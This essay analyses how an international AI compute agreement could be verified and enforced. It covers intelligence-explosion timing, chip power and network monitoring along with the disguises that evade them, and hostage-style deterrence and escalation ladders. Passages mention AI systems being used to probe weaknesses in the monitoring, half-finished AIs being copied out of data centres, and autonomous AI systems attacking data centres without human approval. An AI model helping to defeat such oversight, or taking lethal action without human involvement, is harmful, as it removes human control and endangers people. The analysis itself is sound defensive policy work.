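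Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips of 2030. If each tenfold increase in compute makes it *s* times faster, then after *k* tenfold increases it takes 365 ÷ *s*ᵏ days. By the earlier estimates, *s* is about 5, and *k* is 2 in 2033 and 4 in 2040. The table also includes results for *s* = 3.5 and *s* = 8, the ends of the AI Futures Project's range for the effect of a tenfold cut in compute.

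| Start of year | Compute (2030 = 1) | Duration if *s* = 3.5 | Duration if *s* = 5 | Duration if *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2031 | 5 | 152 days | 118 days | 85 days |
| 2033 | 100 | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2034 | 500 | 12 days | 5 days | 32 hours |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

Most of the drop in how long an intelligence explosion would take happens in the first four years, while inspectors would still be installing their equipment. If the deal began in 2030 and the equipment took two years to prepare, an intelligence explosion would take only about five weeks by the time monitoring started.

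Breakout could come before the explosion ends, because the violator may already have copied its half-finished AI out of the data centre. If getting halfway through the explosion is enough for breakout, the breakout time is about a week in 2033 and seven hours in 2040. If the rival needs three days to confirm the evidence and decide, and one more to carry out the punishment, then in 2033 the alarm would have to come within about three days of the start of the violation. By 2040 even an immediate alarm would be too late, unless the governments had cut those four days to a few hours.

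A violator could make its project harder to notice by using fewer chips, but the project would take longer. Under the fivefold rule, a project using a tenth of the compute would take 73 days in 2033 and about three days in 2040. Inspectors therefore have to consider both how quickly they would notice hidden work and how much of it they could miss.

The one-year starting point is as uncertain as the fivefold rule. *AI 2040* gives two months for the last step to superintelligence without a deal. If the starting point were two months, that step would take two and a half days in 2033. Davidson also says that, without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent a software-driven explosion. The overhang would then do more harm, because it could enable an explosion that would not otherwise happen. He thinks the overhang matters least to people who already expect an explosion to be almost certainly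 fatal, since a faster one could hardly be worse.

The overhang also increases the number of projects that inspectors must watch. If an explosion in 2030 needed all the world's compute, 1 per cent would be enough in 2033 and 0.01 per cent in 2040. Up to 100 projects could therefore have enough in 2033, and up to 10,000 in 2040. Real holdings are far more concentrated, but inspectors would eventually need to closely monitor companies and countries that hardly mattered at the start of the deal.

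### What inspectors would check

A project that broke Plan A's ban would use its chips for training, which changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. If AI systems did the research, much of their work would be inference, which could look from outside the building like answering customers' questions. Inspectors who could detect only training might miss much of the project.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owner declare what its chips are doing. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work is real and permitted, and that the chips did nothing else. The table lists ways to do this at a declared site. The delays for power measurement come from tests or simulations. The other delays are rough judgements, since nobody has timed these methods under a treaty.

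| Method | Violation it could reveal | Delay | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design checks | Hidden rooms, extra power lines or data cables | None, if done before opening | Floor plans and security layout |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Moved, added or rewired chips | Minutes with a live feed, otherwise until the next visit | Equipment, staff and routines |
| Power sensors on chips | Undeclared work | Seconds | When each chip is busy, and with what kind of work |
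| Power meter for the site | Large training runs | Minutes to a day | The site's overall workload |
| Taps on outside cables | Undeclared results leaving the site | Until inspectors ask for the records | Little, if the contents stay with the owner |
| Taps between chips | Undeclared work inside the site | Until someone analyses the data | Potentially parts of the model and its data |
| Re-running samples | False declarations | Hours to days | Code, data and models, inside a secured building |

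### The building and its equipment

Inspectors could start at the design stage. Since 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency has asked states for the design of a nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. While a data centre is being built, inspectors could trace every power line and data cable, so that they know where to put their sensors and can recognise any cable added later.

Once the chips arrive, inspectors could count them, seal the cabinets and install cameras. The cameras would mainly ensure that declared chips stayed where they were. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the MIRI study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they had access to the sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner's representatives accompany inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control,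 to prevent them from planting devices.

Cameras would not reveal a change in what a chip is computing. The owner can make that change without touching the chip, and the rack and its lights would look the same afterwards.

### Power measurement

Different kinds of computation use electricity in different patterns. A sensor clamped around a power cable can record these patterns without access to the owner's software. The owner could more easily falsify readings from a chip's own software than readings from a sensor that belongs to the inspectors.

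In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put such a sensor on one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether the program could detect each disguise after learning from the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the hardest one 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

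A later monitor was built without examples of forbidden work. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work and had a program flag anything different. On the test day he hid 188 episodes of training among permitted inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

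The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. In some of Kimpson's tests with flawed recordings, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that it was failing. They would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. Kimpson also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and his permitted work was little more than one model's normal operation. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would need recordings of all of them.

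An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. This is useful for Plan A, because undeclared inference could count as a violation too. But the monitor would miss forbidden AI research that used the same model as a declared customer service and drew power in the same way.

Inspectors could use less equipment by measuring the whole site's power with one meter. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

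The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations. Over a day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of training runs, and the disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. A day of observation would be short enough in 2033 but too long in 2040. These results come from simulated power data, since they had no measurements from a real site with many chips.

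### How much work a power meter can miss

Recognising a pattern is easier than proving that no extra work took place. The total energy that a site uses is

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀,

where *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ is the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the energy costs per operation, and *E*₀ covers cooling and other overhead. The meter shows only *E*. The energy cost of an operation varies with how the chip performs it, so inspectors can't work out *C*₂ from the total.

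Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declared work could need anything from 60 to 90 units of energy. If the meter reads 90, the site may have done only the declared work, or it may have done that work with 60 units and used the other 30 for something else.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on the Nvidia A100, an older chip. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to hide work could conceal at least 0.41 of that capacity. When inspectors had the most additional information, including the ability to re-run declared work under known conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to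 0.059.

The table converts these shares into time. It assumes that every site hides the same share, that the A100 results hold for later chips, and that a one-year explosion in 2030 speeds up by the fivefold rule.

| Case | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Explosion in 2033 | Explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, worst case | 116% | 13 days | 13 hours |
| Power meter alone, planned schedule | 41% | 27 days | 26 hours |
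| Most additional information | 5.9% | 106 days | 4 days |

A power meter alone would hardly slow a careful violator. Combined with re-running, it could make the violator's project take more than three months in 2033, which would give inspectors time to find it by other means. In 2040, the same equipment would give them only four days. Sensors that are precise enough early in the agreement therefore become inadequate as compute grows.

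### Network taps

Data cables offer a more detailed record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that covers every data cable between a site and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device calculates a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data says.
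2. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Inspectors choose hashes at random and demand the original data behind them.
4. A secured facility checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it.

The owner can watch the line to the inspectors and confirm that it carries only hashes. The device also removes places in ordinary network traffic where someone could hide a message. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, which matters because neither government could easily prove that its chips contained no hidden functions.

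If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random demands find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 demands would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing false reporting in 0.1 per cent of records, however much traffic the site produces. Inspectors who made that many demands a day would probably learn of such cheating within a day. They would need ten times as many to find false reporting in 0.01 per cent of records as quickly.

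Nobody has announced a working version of the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Taps on outside cables also don't detect forbidden work whose results stay inside the data centre, which is a problem for Plan A. They could still keep a secretly trained model from leaving the building, so that the rival could destroy it along with the chips.

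Taps between the chips would reveal more. Baker and colleagues suggest recording random samples of the data that racks, servers or individual chips exchange, and comparing the samples with the declared work. The strongest version would need newly designed hardware that sits next to the chips or shares their packaging. Taps further away would be easier to install but would miss some of the traffic.

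Governments could also prevent some violations by limiting the network connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would make large training runs difficult even if nobody noticed them in time, but it would not stop AI systems inside one group from using inference to do research.

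### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors could check whether a declaration is true by repeating part of the work. The owner would record hashes of its code, data and results at the time of the original run. Inspectors would later choose random segments, and a separate computer cluster would run them again and compare the results.

Both sides must be able to trust the cluster, because it would process the owner's most valuable secrets and the owner would gain if it gave false results. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the rival supplies and secures the machines, while the owner controls what leaves the building. The Oxford Martin report on verification, led by Harack, instead proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Either way, inspectors would receive little more than a pass or a fail.

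Such a cluster could be fairly small. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the work of 10 million H100-equivalents would take 10,000 of them, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices and draw about 7 megawatts. The cluster would also need to be fast, because in 2033 a queue of several days would use up the breakout time.

Re-running can't reveal work that the owner never declared, so inspectors would also have to count how much work the chips did in total. Large AI systems can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the two sides could disagree about whether two runs match. A dishonest owner might invent results that pass a partial re-run without having done the work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

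### What the main studies conclude

The studies by Harack, by Baker and colleagues, and by Scher and Thiergart all conclude that two hostile governments could eventually verify rules on AI data centres. They were published in 2024 and 2025, before Plan A, and none of their proposals was designed for Plan A's deadlines.

Harack and colleagues make the harshest assumptions about technology. They suppose that companies can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties will have to cover secret military uses. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state tries to cheat, but also that verification has strong political support in both capitals. They focus on large training runs and say that governments may later have to cover inference too. Baker and colleagues consider uses of thousands of AI chips over several months.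 That scope suits the early years of Plan A, but by 2033 a violation could take much less time.

The studies differ less about when the methods would be ready. Harack estimates that engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work, but that new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. He expects a working system for data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure device that could be added to existing chips would take less than two years to design and test, but that most other methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues give no overall date, but regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as the quickest methods to start, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they keep quiet.

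All three studies describe the jointly trusted cluster as essential or very useful, and say that no one has built one. They also express doubt that current chips are secure enough to monitor themselves. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD processors. They add that monitoring from outside the chip is imprecise, so it suits situations where a small amount of undeclared work is tolerable. Under Plan A, that amount would be tolerable for only a few years.

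Harack's ratings are most relevant to Plan A. He expects governments could verify ordinary rules for data centres after five years of serious effort, but answers only "maybe" on whether they could detect and respond to a computational emergency. A rival that must notice an intelligence explosion within days needs something closer to the emergency capability.

The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote two of them, and Aaron Scher also contributed to Harack's report. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, who wrote much of the six-layer study, also worked on some of the power experiments. Governments would want tests by people who had no part in the designs.

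### What anyone has built

The best physical results so far come from single chips. Researchers have tested the site-wide power meter only in simulation, and the device for outside cables exists only as a design. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The partners took part willingly, so the pilot did not test these features against a state trying to deceive the testers. No public trial has combined cameras, power sensors, taps and re-running at a large AI site, and American and Chinese inspectors have not jointly tested any of these methods.

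The people who could build such a system are beginning to organise. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations planned what to develop. IFP recommends test sites for the hardware and a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether the parts work together.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the cost at several billion dollars for the first monitoring hardware, and then 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. Testing the hardware against determined opponents will probably take longer than manufacturing it. Davidson points out that a violator might use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. He proposes that AI systems worldwide refuse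 such work, but admits that this is tricky because people improving the monitoring must look for the same weaknesses.

### Transparency and security

Even reliable monitoring may reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that their side could use the information to attack or outmanoeuvre it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides build weapons although both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had some reason to fear that inspections would expose it. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections there to listen to Iraqi military communications.

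Plan A changes part of this trade-off because the rival already knows where the data centres are, whereas in most arms control a state worries that inspectors will help its rival find targets. The remaining secrets are customers' data, the models and any military work on the same chips.

A jointly trusted cluster could protect large secrets well. If it gives inspectors one yes-or-no answer for each of 3,200 tests a day, at most 400 bytes leave the building daily, and copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly seven million years. Small secrets are harder to protect because a single answer could reveal whether a military project exists. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask.

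Governments can also protect secrets by delaying inspection until the information is no longer sensitive. Harack lists the length of this delay as one of the choices negotiators would face. Under Plan A the delay would have to be short, because a report that arrives a month late is too late to stop a violation that takes two weeks.

### Whether foreign sites are easier to inspect

No study has compared monitoring at home and abroad, so the effect of Plan A's geography is a matter of judgement. The sensors would work the same way in Virginia as in Mongolia, but the location would affect what else inspectors could see and who else could get near the machines.

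Foreign sites have some advantages for inspectors. Harack advises states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive places, and a purpose-built site in the Mongolian steppe would not be near an American military base. Chinese inspectors could arrive at short notice without entering the United States. Because the buildings would be new, inspectors could check the design from the start instead of searching an old site for forgotten cables.

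The same location would make spying easier. If China supplied the electricity and carried the data cables, it could study the site's power use and traffic without asking for an inspection. Its intelligence services could also recruit local workers or tamper with building materials. When the United States built a new embassy in Moscow, Soviet workers put listening devices into the structure. American officials stopped construction in 1985, and the building didn't open until 2000. China would have similar worries about a data centre in Canada, which shares intelligence closely with the US.

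The owner could reduce the risk by bringing its own builders and materials, but the rival's inspectors would then have to check that they had not added anything forbidden. Each side would want to watch the other's workers throughout construction. They could do this at a few large sites, but it would slow the plan, under which compute is expected to grow about fivefold a year.

Foreign siting therefore suits published research better than secret work. Chinese observers of an American training run in Mongolia would learn little beyond what the company had to publish anyway. The Pentagon would be much less willing to process intelligence there. For such users, Harack suggests research into movable data centres, which inspectors would check before the owner took them to undisclosed locations. That might satisfy a military, but it would put the chips beyond the rival's reach, so each movable data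 centre would weaken the threat that Plan A relies on.

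## Deciding whether a violation will be punished

Monitors can report a violation, but a government then has to decide whether to shut down or destroy the other side's data centres, and it will probably lose its own if it does. An owner considering cheating has to guess how its rival would decide. If it expects the rival to hesitate, good sensors and well-placed data centres won't deter it.

### Data centres as hostages

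In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares the nuclear balance of terror to the ancient exchange of hostages. Rulers who had no court to enforce a treaty gave each other people to hold, and an American data centre in Mongolia would serve the same purpose. A state also benefits from exposing its own data centres, because it can then get a promise of restraint that its rival would otherwise refuse. Schelling points out that a company benefits similarly from being open to lawsuits, which allows it to borrow money and sign contracts.

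Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between companies. He found that such pledges mostly come with specialised investments that the owner can't undo, and a data centre in the Mongolian steppe is one. He also considered a hostage's value to its holder. In one of his examples, a king has to give up one of two daughters he loves equally, and Williamson advises him to send the plainer one because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. By that standard, a chip that needs both governments' permission to run makes a good hostage, since its owner values it but a thief couldn't use it.

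A hostage that is worthless to its holder, however, doesn't compensate the holder when the other side cheats. Some hostages partly do, as when an employee who leaves early has to repay the cost of training (Raub 2009, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*). Similarly, China would gain compute by seizing American chips in response to a violation, but only if it could use them. Making the chips unusable would remove that gain, though it would also give China less reason to seize them without cause.

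In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman describes a case in which holding a hostage failed to enforce a promise. During a civil war in twelfth-century England, John Marshal gave King Stephen his young son William as a hostage, then broke his word by bringing in supplies and hiring troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil to make more. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. A state that has kept its fabs and copies of its AI models is in a position like John's, because it can replace the data centres it loses. Its rival may be in a position like Stephen's, if it is unwilling to wreck both economies.

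### When cheating pays

In Raub's simplest model, one player decides whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing that trust. Before this decision, the second player may post a hostage, which it loses only if it abuses the trust. The hostage deters abuse if its owner values it more than the extra gain from cheating.

Under Plan A, a cheat might escape punishment, so the condition needs a probability. Let *S* be what the owner gets by complying, *W* what it gets by violating unpunished, and *D* what it gets by violating and being punished. Let *r* be the chance of punishment, which is the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance that the rival then follows through. A violator can expect *rD* + (1 − *r*)*W*, so the owner complies if

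*r* > (*W* − *S*) ÷ (*W* − *D*).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is the loss from punishment. If punishment is certain, *r* is 1 and the rule is the same as Raub's. The values in the table are illustrative, and the last column assumes that monitors detect 80 per cent of violations in time.

| Case | *W* | *S* | *D* | *r* must exceed | Follow-through must exceed |
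|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment undoes most of the gain | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.44 | 56% |
| The violator keeps the time it stole | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.80 | 100% |
| The agreement is worth more to the owner | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.22 | 28% |
| Complying states sometimes suffer punishment | 100 | 54 | 10 | 0.51 | 64% |

In the first case, a rival that is slightly more likely than not to act is enough to deter the owner. In the second, the owner has copied its half-finished AI to a safe place before the punishment arrives, so even a rival that is certain to follow through leaves it indifferent between cheating and complying. Faster detection and searches at the door therefore lower *D* as well as catching cheats.

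The third case shows that governments can strengthen the agreement without making the threat more frightening. If access to AI, trade and shared research raises the value of complying from 60 to 80, the likelihood of punishment needed to deter a violation falls by half.

In the last case, an owner that complies still has a 10 per cent chance of losing its data centres, an outcome worth 0 to it. This lowers the value of complying from 60 to 54 and makes cheating more attractive. Schelling asks whether someone who threatens damage must also guarantee not to inflict it on those who comply. Plan A does need that guarantee, so the agreement has to protect owners from mistaken or invented accusations.

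### The punisher's choice

In his critique for Forethought, Davidson doubts that the rival would punish a violation, because fear of retaliation would protect the violator, unlike in nuclear deterrence. He argues that if China punished an American violation, its own companies and citizens would suffer certain and immediate losses.

Destruction may not even restore China's position, because the US may have copied its models elsewhere and has more chips in cold storage. If China joined the race instead, it would have a better chance than before the deal, because Plan A would have let it nearly catch up in compute and algorithms. Davidson also expects heavy lobbying against punishment. He notes that Nvidia got Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against a decision that would destroy most of the physical economy.

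The best reply is that the punisher isn't trying to win the race. If Chinese leaders believe that the American project could produce an AI that nobody controls, or one that lets the US dominate China, then losing China's data centres may be the lesser harm. The strength of this reply depends on what those leaders believe.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, China's position is worth 50 if it does nothing and the American project turns out well, 20 if both countries lose their data centres, and less than 20 if the project ends in disaster. The table shows how likely disaster must be for China to do better by punishing the violation.

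| Value of a disaster | If punishment removes all the danger | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% |
| −100 | 20% | 33% |
| −1,000 | 3% | 6% |

A leader who regards the disaster as a severe national defeat (the first row) needs to be fairly sure it is coming before acting, while one who thinks it could mean human extinction would act on a small chance. Davidson says the threat of punishment depends on both governments staying strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is unacceptably dangerous. He doubts they would, because presidents change and public support for a slowdown may fade.

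Under Plan A, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, other countries would destroy the chips if they thought the US was about to build superintelligence and conquer the world. Countries would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy, with tariffs, export controls or exclusion from the Olympics as penalties. He then described a case in which the threat fails. In that case, the deal has worked for several years, a new American president favours AI, and researchers have made real progress on making it safe. American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are uneasy but think things will probably be fine, so they don't act, and the US goes ahead.

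Kokotajlo thinks that even this would be better than having no deal, because the world would have had extra years to study the danger and to criticise the companies' safety arguments. He adds that governments that stayed passive would presumably have judged the risk to be modest. But the violator can influence that judgement, and would publish a reassuring safety case and promise to share the benefits. If this lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of disaster from 25 to 15 per cent, that would prevent punishment in the table's middle row, even if punishment would remove all the danger.

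Governments often carry out threats to protect their reputation, even when doing so hurts them, and the same motive could help enforce a limit on computing power. Schelling observes, however, that a government can stake its reputation on a threat only if similar issues will arise later. Raub describes a "golden opportunity", a chance to cheat so attractive that the prospect of later sanctions is not enough to deter it. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme example, because the winner might never have to bargain with anyone again.

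Still, a threat can deter without being certain. In the compliance table's first case, violating the limit would be a bad gamble for the US if it saw a 60 per cent chance that China would punish a detected violation. American planners would find it hard to rule out a chance that high, since they couldn't know how frightened Chinese leaders would be. Davidson's argument is strongest when the violator expects to keep much of its lead after punishment, since it then has little to fear even from a determined rival.

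The threat is also probably more credible coming from the US than from China. Destroying the data centres would widen the American lead in compute, so the US has less reason to hesitate, and the agreement may restrain China better than it restrains the US.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Plan A doesn't say who would declare a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, treats this as the plan's largest flaw. Agreements usually narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. In the scenario, by contrast, countries ban a training method if most of them think it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

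The critic suspects the gap is hard to fill. A procedure that satisfies Washington will tend to alarm Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. China might also refuse to sign because an unstable American president could trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI. One of the plan's authors invited critics to propose something better and said the group might work on it later.

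A decision procedure has to specify who can order the destruction of compute. If one leader can order it alone, the response is quick, but a single bad judgement could ruin both economies. Requiring approval from a legislature or an international panel lowers that risk but slows the response. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over which countries get the power to destroy compute.

Punishment would be more likely if several governments each had the power to impose it. If three governments could each act alone, and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one acted would be 66 per cent, above the 56 per cent needed in the compliance table's first case. But their choices would hardly be independent, since all three would be reading the same evidence. Any of the three could also act by mistake.

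The evidence may be hard to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would start with so few, and ground radar found nothing. A Chinese official who learns that AI systems at an American site seem to be automating research has no comparable way to check. The chips may be running what the owner declared, and the two sides may disagree about whether that work is dangerous.

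Kokotajlo's remedy is for companies to publish logs of their research in real time, so that rival companies, academics and foreign governments can examine them. He compares this to a court in which lawyers argue both sides, and prefers it to monthly visits from auditors, who might be fooled. Even so, his greatest worry about the whole plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Open logs should help with research that a company declares, but they help less with work it leaves out, and a public argument among experts could last longer than the breakout time.

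Schelling suggests instead attaching the threat to acts that are easy to observe, even if they do no harm in themselves, such as carrying a weapon. If a rule leaves room for judgement, both sides will want to use that room to avoid a painful punishment once a violation has happened. A compute agreement could punish an owner for blocking an inspector, cutting a sensor's cable or keeping chips at an unregistered site. Officials can establish such facts in hours without agreeing on what counts as an intelligence explosion.

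This would not cover dangerous work done in full view of working sensors. For that, the parties could agree in advance on a list of banned techniques, and a panel with members from both countries could add to it. The list would always lag behind research, but a government accused of a violation could no longer claim ignorance of the rule.

The procedure also needs a warning stage, in which the accused state can explain itself or shut the site down. In 2033, when an intelligence explosion might take two weeks, the warning could last perhaps a day. A longer warning would give a real violator time to copy its models and prepare its defences.

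### False alarms

Suppose the agreement covers 200 sites, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of producing a false alarm serious enough to reach the two governments. The governments would face an average of two such alarms a year, or twenty in a decade. If leaders had a 1 per cent chance of responding to each by destroying data centres, the chance of at least one mistaken destruction in ten years would be about 18 per cent.

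Real violations should be much rarer than false alarms. If a violation occurs every 20 years and monitors detect 80 per cent of them, a genuine alarm would come about once every 25 years. With about two false alarms a year, only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine, and officials who had seen dozens of false ones might dismiss it.

Further checks would help. The table assumes that each one clears 95 per cent of false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of real alarms. The last column uses the compliance table's first case, in which *r* must exceed 0.44.

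| Tests an alarm must pass | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Violations that pass every test | Follow-through must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 2 | 2% | 80% | 56% |
| One extra check | 0.1 | 26% | 72% | 62% |
| Two extra checks | 0.005 | 87% | 65% | 69% |

With two extra checks, leaders could be reasonably confident that an alarm was real. But each check also lets some violators escape, so the rival has to be more willing to act on the alarms that remain, which higher confidence would probably make it. The checks also take time, and they have to be independent, because a power sensor and a network tap that send their data through the same faulty software could both raise the same false alarm.

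### Suspending part of the compute

The governments would need much less confidence to impose a penalty they could reverse. A rival could withhold continue messages from one suspect site while inspectors examined it, instead of destroying every exposed data centre. If the 200 sites are the same size, the owner would lose about 0.01 per cent of its annual compute when one stops for a week. Two false alarms a year would bring the loss to 0.02 per cent, which the accuser could compensate for with compute or cash.

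Schelling recommends dividing large threats into small ones. In his example, a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid may not be believed, because this would hurt the donor too, but it can credibly threaten to cut a little for each small misuse of funds. Making the first cuts then shows that it will make more. An all-or-nothing threat also encourages a violator to proceed in small steps, none of which is serious enough to justify the full punishment.

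Suppose that a small violation gains the owner 2 points on the earlier scale. The rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing it but, if it does, only a 1 per cent chance of responding with total destruction, which would lose the owner 90 points. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.01 × 90 = 0.72 points, which is less than the gain. After twenty such violations, the owner has gained 40 points, as much as from one large violation. Now suppose that the rival can instead suspend some of the owner's chips, which would lose the owner 5 points, and does so in 90 per cent of the cases it notices. The expected penalty rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6 points, which is more than the gain.

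Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced the idea of MAIM, likewise want rivals to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, so that each knows which response to expect at which stage. An escalation ladder for a compute agreement might look like this:

| Event | Response | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails or an inspector is turned away | Suspend that site until inspectors have access | Duty officers |
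| Inspectors find undeclared work | Suspend all of that company's sites | Ministers |
| The owner state blocks the investigation | Suspend all exposed compute | Head of government |
| The owner state defeats the locks | Seize or destroy the sites | Head of government, after a final warning |

Small penalties are less useful against a violator that is already racing. By the fivefold rule, taking away 10 per cent of its compute would lengthen a 15-day explosion by only about a day. The rival would have to shut down about 63 per cent of the compute to halve the speed. The first steps serve as penalties and allow time for investigation, but the rival must be able to move from them to a full shutdown within hours. By 2040, when the whole explosion might take 14 hours, there may be time for only one step.

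Penalties that are easy to impose are also easier to abuse, and a state could use a one-week suspension to put pressure on its rival in a trade dispute. The agreement could limit each side to a fixed number of suspensions a year and charge it for those that uncover nothing. It should also keep the accused state from treating a suspension as the start of a general destruction of its compute. Schelling argues that limited nuclear retaliation becomes more credible when neither side can wipe out the other's forces, because neither will mistake a small strike for an attempt to do so. Compute that the rival can't reach, such as chips in cold storage, might provide similar reassurance.

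### Automatic triggers

To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Punishment would then be almost certain to follow detection, and it would begin in minutes. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, *r* would be 0.8, well above the 0.44 needed in the first case.

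Schelling explains why a government might want to give up control in this way. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, which makes it pointless to threaten the driver. An automatic trigger would similarly protect a president from lobbying and blackmail.

During the Cold War, American troops in Europe served as a trip-wire, as a University of California, San Diego, text on *credible commitments* explains. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill many of them, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war after that. American leaders would still have had to decide whether to fight, but the troops' presence made it much more likely that they would. Chinese inspectors living at the American sites in Mongolia could play a similar but weaker role, because a violator would have to deceive or remove them.

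With a fully automatic trigger, nobody could stop a false alarm from causing destruction. In the earlier example, two extra checks leave 0.005 false alarms a year, which means about a 5 per cent chance of mistaken destruction within a decade. With only one extra check, the chance is about 63 per cent. A violator could also try to hack the trigger, or a third country could fake a violation to set the two powers against each other.

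Governments would also have to trust AI systems with weapons while still trying to find out whether AI could be trusted at all. In Alexander's outline of Plan A, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear missiles only around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems share human aims. The AI could then refuse a reckless order. Davidson's triggers would be needed years earlier, and they would start an attack instead of preventing one.

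They also appear to conflict with an understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). A missile attack on a foreign data centre would almost certainly count as a major military operation, so under the understanding an AI system could not launch one alone.

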